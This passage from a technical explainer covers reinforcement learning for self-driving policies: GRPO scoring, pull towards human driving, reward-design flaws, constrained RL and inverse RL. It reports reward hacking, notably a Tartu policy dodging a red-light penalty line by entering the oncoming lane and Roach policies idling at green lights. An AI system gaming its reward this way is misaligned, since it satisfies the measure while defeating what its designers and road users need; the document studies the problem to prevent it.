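where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For an example with four plans, take the three cars on the right-hand bend from the discussion of PDMS, and add the faster car as it would have scored without touching the kerb. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.37.

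| Plan | Reward (PDMS) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, stays on the road | 0.98 | +1.02 |
| Slow and safe | 0.83 | +0.62 |
| Stands still | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| Faster, clips the kerb | 0 | −1.60 |

Training makes the top two plans more likely and the kerb plan much less likely, but hardly changes the probability of standing still. The effect on standing still depends on the other plans it is compared with. If another slow, safe plan with a score of 0.83 replaced the kerb plan, standing still would have an advantage of −1.57.

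If all four plans hit the kerb, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scene. GRPO therefore needs a starting policy that gets some plans right. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in score. In a group that scores 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, the last plan has an advantage of −1.73, a larger penalty than the kerb plan received for leaving the road.

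The update then usually limits each change, as PPO does. Liu and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Their training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about driving from 55.5 percent for the base model to 76.5 percent, but this does not directly measure how a car would drive. *FocusDrive* (2026) uses PDMS as the reward. The model writes its reasoning and then the coordinates of its path, and a program scores only the path. The training makes the whole text more or less likely, including the unchecked reasoning.

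*Qwen-Drive-1.0* compares eight five-second plans per scene. Its rewards combine PDMS on NAVSIM scenes, people's ratings of plans on Waymo scenes, and distance from the recorded path, so a program can't verify all of them. The finished model has a PDMS of 90.7, below the 94.6 that DrivoR reached without reinforcement learning. In the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim, reinforcement learning halved the share of drives that left the road, from 24 to 12 percent, and raised the score for driving without at-fault incidents from 0.27 to 0.37.

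Reinforcement learning may also make these models rely more on their camera images. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) compares driving models before and after this training, using a measure of how much each model's PDMS depends on those images. The measure rose in every pair, by 1.4 points for Qwen-Drive and by 17.7 for NoRD. This would make sense if the cloned models had partly been extrapolating from their own past movement, as in the copycat problem. A model that relies more on its cameras may also lose more performance when the images are poor. Standard GRPO trains only on clean images.

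### Whether the pull towards people limits improvement

If training penalises a policy for departing from human driving, it might never learn to drive better than people do. How much this matters depends on the strength of the pull. For a single decision with reward $R$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, in the form that Liu and colleagues use, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

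where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the cloned policy. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the clone brakes with probability 0.999 and swerves with probability 0.001, although swerving would earn 1 more in reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy still swerves less than 1 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it swerves 96 percent of the time. A strong pull can preserve a fatal habit, but a modest one gives way when the reward is large.

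The policy still has to sample a swerve before it can learn that swerving works. Fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight plans sampled from this clone would include one. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* varies its plans by bending them smoothly, because independent noise at each point would only make the path jittery. Each of its three noise steps moves a point by about 1.7 metres along the road but only 0.26 metres sideways. These steps are therefore unlikely to change a plan to wait behind the van into a plan to go round it, unless the model's written reasoning changes too.

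Some designs put a hard limit on how far reinforcement learning can depart from human driving. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep the cloned policy fixed and use PPO to train a small add-on with about 1 percent as many parameters. They point out that because the policy chooses among 8,192 paths drawn from recorded driving, it can't make a tight U-turn or a three-point turn, however large the reward. In RAD, a drive ends when the car strays too far from the human's path, so a safe detour that no human took may count as a failure.

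The experiments suggest that the pull towards human driving does less harm than these restrictions. In RAD, the policy trained with some cloning crashed less than the one trained without it. NOMAD's policy was pulled towards the behaviour of drivers who keep right, but it still learned to drive in a city where traffic keeps left. Self-play without the clone did reach its goals slightly more often.

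Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, have nearly the opposite worry, that ordinary fine-tuning changes too much. An update meant to prevent a crash can also alter the policy in situations it already handled well. They leave the original policy $\pi$ untouched and add a correction:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

The gate $g$ is 1 only when the original policy would eventually crash but a different response can still bring the car back to safety. The correction $\delta$, trained with PPO, then steers the car back to a situation the original policy can handle, and the gate closes. In 1,708 simulated nuPlan scenes, this reduced safety incidents by 48 percent.

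Guan and Li describe this as a guarantee of safety after recoverable disturbances. The proof assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state. In practice, neural networks estimate when to open the gate, and their estimates can be wrong. The method is the strictest version of the idea that rewards should only correct dangerous failures, so it deliberately leaves ordinary driving unchanged and can't improve it.

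### A few seconds of a recorded scene

Another objection is that much of this training is barely closed-loop. When the reward is the PDMS of a single plan, the model observes a scene once and outputs a path, which a program scores over four seconds among replayed traffic. The model never observes the results of its plan, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. The score also ignores anything after those four seconds, so it doesn't penalize a plan that leaves the car badly placed in the fifth.

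Lu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues go further by letting their policies choose new actions as the drive unfolds. But the other vehicles still follow a recording, so the policy can't learn that pulling out makes an oncoming driver brake. Lu and colleagues kept their segments to ten seconds partly to limit how far the car drifted from the recording.

Scoring single plans can improve closed-loop driving. After reinforcement learning that scored one plan at a time, Qwen-Drive left the road half as often in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator. Staying on the road may be the easiest improvement to carry over to closed-loop driving, since kerbs don't react to the car. The result is much weaker evidence of improvement in merging or taking turns with other drivers.

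NVIDIA's AlpaGym is an open-source framework for training a driving policy inside the AlpaSim simulator. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* documentation, the simulator sends the policy camera images, the car's own motion and its route. The policy returns a path, the simulator moves the car, and the cycle repeats. When the drive ends, AlpaGym computes a reward for the whole drive and uses GRPO to update the policy. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) adds that the release includes a learned traffic model whose vehicles react to the car.

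NVIDIA's *How to Post-Train Autonomous Vehicle Models in Closed-Loop with NVIDIA Alpamayo* (2026) suggests starting with a simple reward, with weights of +1 for progress, −10 for collisions, −5 for leaving the road and −0.01 for distance from the recorded path. The recorded path therefore still has a small influence on the reward, even when the traffic no longer matches the recording.

Closed-loop training with realistic images takes a lot of computing power and storage. AlpaGym's default model has 10 billion parameters and needs two graphics processors even for a minimal run, and the full set of reconstructed scenes takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Lim and colleagues, who also trained in AlpaSim, had their policy make decisions only twice a second, partly to reduce rendering. NVIDIA's guide covers how to run the training but gives no driving scores from before and after it, so it doesn't show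 how much a policy gains from traffic that reacts.

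## How reward functions for driving go wrong

NVIDIA suggests weights of +1 for progress and −10 for a collision. How strongly these discourage collisions depends on how much progress reward a car can earn on a trip. If the total is 100, a car that crashes just before its destination still scores about 90, while a car that never leaves its parking space scores 0.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes like this in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the publications in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. They propose eight sanity checks, most of which a designer can apply before training.

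| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result |
| 2. Preference ordering | A drive that people agree is worse gets the higher return |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving pays even at a crash rate nobody would accept |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained policy behaves badly because bad behaviour pays |
| 5. Missing attributes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
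| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy looks good |
| 8. Incomplete specification | The publication omits the reward, discount factor, time step or rules for ending a drive |

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a flaw. Checks 5 to 8 give only warnings, but the warnings are common. Nine of the publications covered in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) have no term for comfort. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. Trial and error can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and the designers then often train for longer.

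### Crashing compared with staying parked

To test whether reward functions rank drives as people do, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine reward functions Knox and colleagues could evaluate, seven gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher return.

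The same thing can happen in the middle of a drive. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car blocked by an obstacle. If the reward function subtracts 0.1 for every second of delay and 10 for a collision, waiting more than 100 seconds loses more reward than hitting the obstacle. Many of the reward functions they reviewed also subtract the same amount for any collision, whether the car scrapes a bumper or hits a pedestrian at speed. One alternative makes the penalty proportional to $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the car's speed.

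A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still encourage far too much risk. The risk tolerance check adds a third drive, which reaches the destination safely, and looks for the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

If a reward function gives +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked, driving has the same expected return as staying parked when the car crashes on half its trips. The car then completes one trip for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, it covers 15 km per crash on ten-kilometre trips. A policy that crashes every 16 km therefore has a higher expected return than a parked car.

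Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

A policy trained on a lenient reward may still drive much better than the reward requires. In self-play on Waymo scenes, agents received +1 for reaching a goal and −0.75 for a collision. A policy could crash in more than half of the scenes and still average a positive reward, yet the trained agents rarely collided. A policy that can reach its goal without crashing gains nothing by crashing. The leniency matters when safety conflicts with something else the reward encourages, such as saving time.

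Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a half-trained policy crashes often and may learn never to move if each crash brings a large penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the weights have a meaning outside the simulator. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes later than the passenger would have. Progress is also hard to price. A taxi that always stops halfway covers the same average share of the route as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but most passengers would much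 prefer the second.

### Paying for the method instead of the result

Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good driving, so that a policy has something to learn from before it can complete a trip. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 publications. The added rewards encouraged policies to stay near the middle of the lane, overtake, avoid changing lanes or keep the steering wheel straight. Each of these behaviours is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

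*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of research in the CARLA simulator, lists a small bonus for every moment without a collision as another common reward. A car can earn this bonus indefinitely by staying parked.

Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. The best-known method gives each situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the destination, and adds

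$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward when the car moves from $s$ to $s'$. If $\gamma$ is 1, a car that drives in a circle gains on the way towards the destination exactly what it loses on the way back. A bonus for getting closer, with no charge for moving away, would pay it again on every lap. None of the eight closely studied publications with shaped rewards separated the shaping from the actual objective or discussed such a guarantee.

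### The price of a collision in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, University of Tartu, August 2026) gives the most detailed account of a driving reward going wrong. The team wants to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, so it trained policies on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. The reward closely follows Gigaflow's. Each training episode put 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, along with stationary cars and pedestrians who crossed the road on fixed paths.

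A vehicle earned 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints were about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision at $v$ metres per second cost

$$C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

where $C$ was a random weight between 0 and 1 for each vehicle. At 10 metres per second, a collision therefore cost at most 2, the same as eight waypoints or about 40 seconds of driving.

An episode had up to eight waypoints, so a successful trip earned about 2, leaving out the small rewards for lane position and speed. With the highest collision weight, crashing halfway at 10 metres per second scored −1, which was correctly lower than the 0 for staying parked. But driving had the same average score as staying parked when only one trip in three succeeded, which amounts to a crash every 400 metres.

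When they crashed, vehicles with $C$ of at least 0.5 lost all later reward in addition to incurring the penalty. Suppose a risky manoeuvre saves five seconds, enough time to reach one more waypoint. If the penalty of 2 is the only loss, the manoeuvre raises expected reward when the chance of a collision is below about 11 percent. If the vehicle also loses a further minute of driving, worth 3 in reward, the threshold falls to about 5 percent.

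A vehicle with $C = 0.1$ lost only 0.2 in the same collision, less than it earned for one waypoint, and kept driving. Sisask and colleagues wanted some reckless drivers in the traffic, and the low weights produced them. Late in training, 49 percent of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19 percent of random pairs would include one. For the tests, the team set $C$ and the other reward weights to their highest values.

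### Driving round the red line

The Tartu team trained two networks, a simple one and a transformer (the type of network used in language models). Both did far worse than Gigaflow.

| Test | Simple network | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

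The reward is only one possible cause. The networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on 57 to 630 years of driving, none of it on CARLA's maps, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow. But in CARLA, the transformer hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost much of its score by leaving the route or breaking traffic rules, so the team watched recordings of these failures.

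In an inspection of 110 of the transformer's red-light violations, about 84 percent happened because the training simulator and CARLA defined a violation differently. In these cases, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. The training simulator allowed this, but CARLA counted it as a violation if the car had not fully entered the junction.

In the other 16 percent, the policy was hacking its reward. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalised vehicles for touching it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy moved into that lane and entered the junction without a penalty.

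The reward weights explain why a detour could be worthwhile. At the highest settings, the penalty for crossing the line was 1. Waiting ten seconds, the longest a light stayed in one state during training, delayed two waypoints worth a total of 0.5. The penalty for facing the wrong way in a lane was at most 0.25 per second, so a detour of less than two seconds incurred a penalty smaller than the reward delayed by waiting.

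*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from hacking that exploits gaps in the environment, but calls the boundary fuzzy. The Tartu case falls on that boundary because penalising cars for running red lights is reasonable, but the line the simulator used to detect it was too short. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. They can't fully explain why Gigaflow's cars hardly ever ran red lights, since as far as they know Gigaflow modelled and penalised them in a very similar way.

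### Which rules the Tartu policy learned

The transformer learned some rules without a specific reward for them. In 128 test scenes, it started in the wrong lane for its next turn, and it changed to the correct lane before turning in all but one. It usually moved over early for right turns, but only one to three seconds before left turns.

The policy learned to avoid other cars but did not learn which car should give way. In 63 scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached from a side road with a stop line. They would have collided if neither had changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way when the other car should have. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene, so it apparently did not use them to decide which car had priority.

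The map didn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the reward did not penalise crossing either kind of line and gave the policy no reason to use those markings. In CARLA, the policy often drove past stop signs. Of 117 such violations, 62 percent happened when there was no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24 percent, the policy gave way but stopped before or after the sign. The remaining 14 percent were dangerous.

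At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 percent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 percent, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71 percent and in front in 15 percent. The team counts passing behind as yielding, although a pedestrian might not feel that the car had yielded. The reward penalized hitting a pedestrian but not frightening one. The simulated pedestrians also kept walking whatever the car did, so the policy never encountered one who hesitated or stepped back.

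The policy also relied on other road users to resolve conflicts. In some CARLA scenes, similar to the example of the double-parked van, it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither made room for the other.

A penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian would be fairly easy to add. Rewarding a car for giving way at a stop line is much harder, and the team has not found a general algorithm to detect when a car has done so. They suggest learning this behaviour from human driving.

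### More terms, and waiting at green lights

Designers often respond to these failures by adding terms. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) introduced what became the standard example, a policy for CARLA called Roach. Hand-written rules compute the speed, position and direction the car should have at each moment, and the reward depends on how closely the car matches these targets. The policy receives feedback at every step, so it learns quickly. In the original tests it scored 95 out of 100, against 87 for CARLA's autopilot, but these tests had none of the benchmark's staged emergencies.

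Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach in a newer version of CARLA with faster traffic and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward without risking a crash. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10, and matching the desired speed earns 1 point a second. A car that never moves earns at least 30 of 40 points in every cycle, while a novice that tries to drive on green may crash and earn nothing more.

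Most training runs eventually got past this stage, but even fully trained policies slowed down when approaching a green light. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the policies were trying to catch the next red one. The rules behind the reward also limit how well the policy can drive. They set its lane in advance and end the drive if the car moves more than 3.5 metres away from it, so the policy can't choose another lane to suit the traffic.

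### CaRL pays only for the route

Jaeger and colleagues' own policy, CaRL, earns reward only for covering its route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in step $t$, so the whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 during good driving and lower during a minor infraction. A major infraction, such as a collision or leaving the road, ends the drive. The extra penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

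Driving 4 km/h over the speed limit halves the reward for that stretch. A near miss halves the reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. If the car does both while covering a tenth of its route, it earns 2.5 points instead of 10. Driving in the oncoming lane earns nothing but doesn't end the drive, so a car that goes round a double-parked van loses only the points for those few metres. Waiting at a green light also earns nothing.

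Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards at different mini-batch sizes, the number of samples PPO uses for each update to the network's weights. Large mini-batches allow many simulators to run at once, which makes it practical to train on far more driving. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the CARLA driving score over five training runs.

| Reward | 256 samples | 1,024 samples |
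|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Policies trained on Roach's reward function with the larger mini-batch got stuck standing still on many routes, where they received reward for having the right position and direction. CaRL's reward function gives no reward for this. Jaeger and colleagues think larger mini-batches remove random variation that might otherwise have helped a policy escape.

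The best scores for the two rewards, 38 and 34, are too close to show that CaRL's reward is much better on the same amount of driving. Its main advantage is that training can be scaled up. With 300 million samples instead of 10 million, and some changes to the network and its inputs, CaRL reached 64. An imitation-trained planner scored 62 and a hand-written one scored 73, but the hand-written planner received information about coming emergencies that the others lacked.

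CaRL's reward still fails the preference check, because a car that crashes halfway gets 49 points and a car that never moves gets none. This happens because Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept $T$ small, so that a beginner wouldn't be punished for trying to drive. A car already on its way loses points in a crash mainly because it can no longer earn the reward for the rest of the route. Without discounting, it loses 91 points if it crashes after a tenth of the route but only 6 if it crashes after 95 percent, even though the people in the other car are hurt just as badly.

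CaRL still uses some reward shaping. One factor in its reward falls as the car moves away from the middle of its lane, because without it the policy ignored lane markings and used the whole width of the road. In nuPlan, where each scene lasts 15 seconds, the policy drove too aggressively because it had no more reward to lose once it finished the route. Jaeger and colleagues therefore gave 60 of the 100 points for getting through the scene without a serious infraction. A parked car now scores about 60 points and a car that crashes halfway about 50, but driving still scores higher on average than parking if a little over one trip in five succeeds and the rest crash halfway.

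### Keeping risk separate from reward

Constrained reinforcement learning avoids fixing a collision's price in points. The designer instead limits the expected risk, and training looks for the policy with the highest return within that limit:

$$\max_\pi J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{risk}}(\pi) < \epsilon$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected return from driving, and $J_{\text{risk}}$ is the expected total of a separate penalty, such as 1 for each collision. One common method automatically adjusts the weight on this penalty during training, raising it while $J_{\text{risk}}$ is above the limit and lowering it while $J_{\text{risk}}$ is below.

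*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, limits risk at every decision. A planner trained on human driving proposes several paths, and two critics estimate the task return and risk of each. If any paths are below the risk limit, the policy chooses among them for task return. Otherwise, a separate recovery policy takes over to minimise risk.

For the double-parked van, suppose the risk limit is 0.01 and the planner proposes three paths.

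| Path | Task return | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 0.001 |
| Edge forward to see | 3 | 0.004 |
| Pass now | 5 | 0.03 |

CIMRL's rule excludes "pass now", which leaves edging forward with the highest return. With a single reward that subtracts 10 for a collision, "pass now" would have the highest return, at 4.7 points. The penalty would have to be above 77 to change that, and the next situation would need a different penalty.

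In Waymax, the planner's most probable path led to collisions in 41 percent of scenes, compared with 17 percent for CIMRL. But CIMRL left the road in 22 percent of scenes, compared with 14 percent for the planner's path. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the proposed paths collided in 18 percent of scenes and left the road in 25 percent. Booher and colleagues blame much of the remaining failure on the planner, whose goals could drift off the road. On 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro, CIMRL had 18 percent fewer collisions than the cloned policy and got stuck 45 percent less often. Booher and colleagues did not test the same system with risk and reward combined, so the benefit of separating the two is unknown.

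The constraint also works only as well as the risk estimates. For a car to average one collision in 300,000 km, its risk over a 300-metre stretch must be about one in a million. A network would need an enormous amount of experience to distinguish that risk from one in ten thousand, and the recovery policy can't help if the critic's estimate is too low.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested five constrained algorithms on recorded scenes in a simulator with reactive traffic. Collisions and road departures each carried a penalty of 2. On Waymo scenes, the average penalty per scene was 0.16 for the recorded human drives and between 1.15 and 2.61 for the trained policies. The policy with the lowest average penalty also reached its destination least often, in 67 percent of scenes, compared with 81 to 89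 percent for the others.

Each policy then received a forecast of how soon it might next collide or leave the road. The forecast lowered the cost for four of the five algorithms on Waymo scenes. On nuPlan scenes, it lowered the cost for three and more than doubled it for the other two. The constraints removed the need to hand-pick weights for the safety terms, but the task reward still needed hand-picked weights for progress, direction and lane position.

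None of these methods provides the test for giving way that the Tartu team lacked. People watching two drives can often tell which car gave way properly, even if they cannot write the rule. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such judgements to correct a hand-written reward. People compare drives by the trained policy with drives by a reference policy, and the method changes the reward only for moments that the original reward scored too highly. In Tartu, this might lower the reward for going round the red line without affecting ordinary lane changes, but people could correct only the faults that appeared in the drives they compared.

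## Why reward-trained cars drive unlike people, and what human data changes

In the Tartu tests, the car on the main road often gave way to a car that should have waited, and nobody crashed. Copies of one policy can use any workable rule for who goes first, as long as they all follow it. An unusual rule becomes dangerous when one of the drivers is a person who expects the usual one. Reward-trained policies also tend to hurry, for a reason unrelated to other drivers. Human driving data can reduce both problems, and a surprisingly small amount seems to help a lot.

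### Conventions that earn the same reward

Driving is partly a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what others choose and more than one shared choice works. Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road, and each can keep to its own left or its own right. They pass safely if both choose the same side and collide if they don't. With +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, the two cars earn:

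| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeps left | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Car keeps right | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Everybody keeping left and everybody keeping right are both equilibria, meaning that no driver gains by changing sides alone. Which one self-play reaches depends on the policy's random starting point. If the other car keeps right with probability $p$, keeping right earns $2p-1$ on average and keeping left earns $1-2p$. Suppose an untrained policy keeps right 55 percent of the time. Keeping right then earns 0.1 and keeping left −0.1, so training makes keeping right more common. Because the other car runs the same policy, the advantage grows until every car keeps right. A policy that starts at 45 percent ends up on the left in the same way. Both policies earn the maximum reward among copies of themselves, but the one that keeps left would drive into oncoming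 traffic in Boston.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten agents in a simple traffic game. The agents moved around a grid, earning 1 for each goal and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across 20 training runs, two incompatible conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observations of an existing convention, two for each agent, were enough to guide self-play to it. Cloning the same 20 observations did not produce a good driver. In self-play, the observations only had to steer the agents toward one convention, because the agents could learn the rest from the reward.

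The map or the reward in a driving simulator usually determines which side of the road cars drive on, but many other conventions are left open. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that copies of a policy may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times would allow. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second that a simulated driver needs to respond, but 14 metres in the full second that a person might need. Pulling in five metres ahead of another copy may therefore be safe even when it would be unsafe with a person driving the car behind.

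### Why the policies hurry

Discounting rewards a policy for arriving early, even on an empty road. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) used a discount factor of 0.99 at ten steps a second. Their self-play policy without human data finished its drives in 38 steps on average, while the policy with human data took 64. Reaching the goal is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64, so hurrying raises the return by about 30 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues describe people as "satisficing", meaning they want to arrive on time but don't try to arrive as early as possible.

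A discount factor of 0.999 would reduce the gain from hurrying by the same amount to less than 3 percent, but giving more weight to distant rewards generally makes advantage estimates noisier and learning slower.

Simulator design can add to the problem. Many simulators remove each car when it reaches its goal, so the policy never has to drive sensibly afterwards. According to *SPACeR*, agents trained this way mostly stop at the goal if the simulator leaves them in the scene.

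Much of the difference between reward-trained cars and human drivers is in speed. Cornelisse and colleagues compared each car's position with that of the human in the same recording. A policy trained without human data was on average 13.3 metres ahead or behind along the route but only 2.4 metres to the side. It mostly took the same path as the human, but much faster. In videos, the sideways difference usually came from swerving round other cars.

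### Adding reward terms by hand

Designers can add a penalty for each unwanted habit, which is how Gigaflow's reward came to have nine terms. But a small penalty may not remove an unwanted convention. Suppose the two-car example now includes a penalty of 0.5 for keeping left. If every car keeps left, each earns 0.5, and a car that switches to the right alone earns −1, so keeping left is still an equilibrium. The penalty only shifts the tipping point, so self-play ends up on the right if the untrained policy keeps right more than 37.5 percent of the time. Keeping left stops being an equilibrium only when the penalty is above 2, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

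The designer also has to notice the convention and find a way to compute it. This is easy for driving on the correct side of the road, but the Tartu team could not find a general algorithm for giving way.

### Inferring the reward from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain recorded human driving, and a policy can then train on that reward. Abbeel and Ng introduced the best-known early version in 2004. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer has chosen:

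$$R(s) = w_1\varphi_1(s) + w_2\varphi_2(s) + \dots$$

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) explains that the method searches for weights that give the human a higher reward than any of the trained policies. It then trains a new policy with those weights, adds it to the comparison and repeats.

*Learning to Drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Braghin and Wang, 2020) gives a small example that uses the same kind of reward with a different algorithm. A person drove a simulated car along a straight road with a speed limit and a stop sign. The recovered weights on the reward's three features were 0.55 for how well the car stopped at the sign, 0.16 for how far it exceeded the limit and 0.29 for how harshly it accelerated or braked. The team included 30 bad drives among the 150 recorded because perfect driving would have left every penalty at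 zero. The road had no other traffic and the reward had no feature for it, so the method could not have measured how much the driver cared about giving way.

In *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that most inverse reinforcement learning methods for driving still use weighted sums of hand-designed features, which makes them hard to apply in cities. They use a neural network as the reward function, so the designer doesn't have to list the features, but a more basic difficulty remains.

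The same driving can fit many rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including whatever the human did. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. More sensible rewards may also fit the recordings equally well. A driver who waits behind the double-parked van while a car approaches may fear a collision, may not want to make the other driver brake, or may dislike crossing the centre line. The three motives lead to different driving when the oncoming car is far enough away to slow down comfortably, or when the road is empty.

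This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who only wants the best policy needs only a reward with the same best policies as the true one. In driving, however, two rewards can agree on all the recorded streets and disagree in unrecorded traffic, where self-play policies spend much of their training.

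Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning removes part of the ambiguity by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the better path $\tau$:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau)}$$

If drivers wait behind the van 73 percent of the time and pass it 27 percent of the time, the reward for waiting must be about 1 higher than the reward for passing. A constant reward no longer fits, because it would make both choices equally common. The frequencies still don't explain why people wait.

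Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this method at the self-driving company Motional. They trained a network on more than 500 hours of human driving in Las Vegas to score the candidate paths that remained after a separate filter removed unsafe ones. The planner drove a real car in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. However, a policy that trains on a learned reward for billions of steps has far more opportunity to find situations where the reward is wrong than a planner that only ranks a few sensible paths.

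### Pulling self-play towards a human anchor

Researchers can use an anchor policy without working out why people drive as they do. They clone human driving, freeze the clone as the anchor, and train the self-play policy with the KL penalty that Wang and colleagues used to adapt their Boston clone to Singapore. The penalty is $\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $\tau$ now stands for the anchor policy and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. It applies in the situations the self-play policy reaches, so the anchor still influences the policy after the car drifts off course, although the anchor's actions there may be poor.

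In the two-car example, a policy that chooses each side half of the time expects the same reward from either, so even a weak pull to the right is enough to make it keep right. If following the anchor would cause a crash, the reward can outweigh the pull. Wang and colleagues show this with an anchor that pulls left. A clone trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and soon had a head-on collision. After self-play on the Boston map, the cars kept right, even though the anchor was still the Singapore clone. The starting positions and goals on the Boston lanes probably helped make them keep right.

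The idea of keeping reward-trained agents close to human behaviour came to driving from games. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, agents trained by self-play coordinated badly with people, and keeping their play closer to how people play made them better partners.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried it on driving in 2024 and called the method human-regularised PPO. They cloned 30 minutes of human driving from 200 scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, then ran self-play in the same scenes. The policy earned +1 for reaching its goal, and a car that collided or left the road was simply removed. The table gives results on 10,000 unseen scenes, in percent.

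| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Goals reached among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
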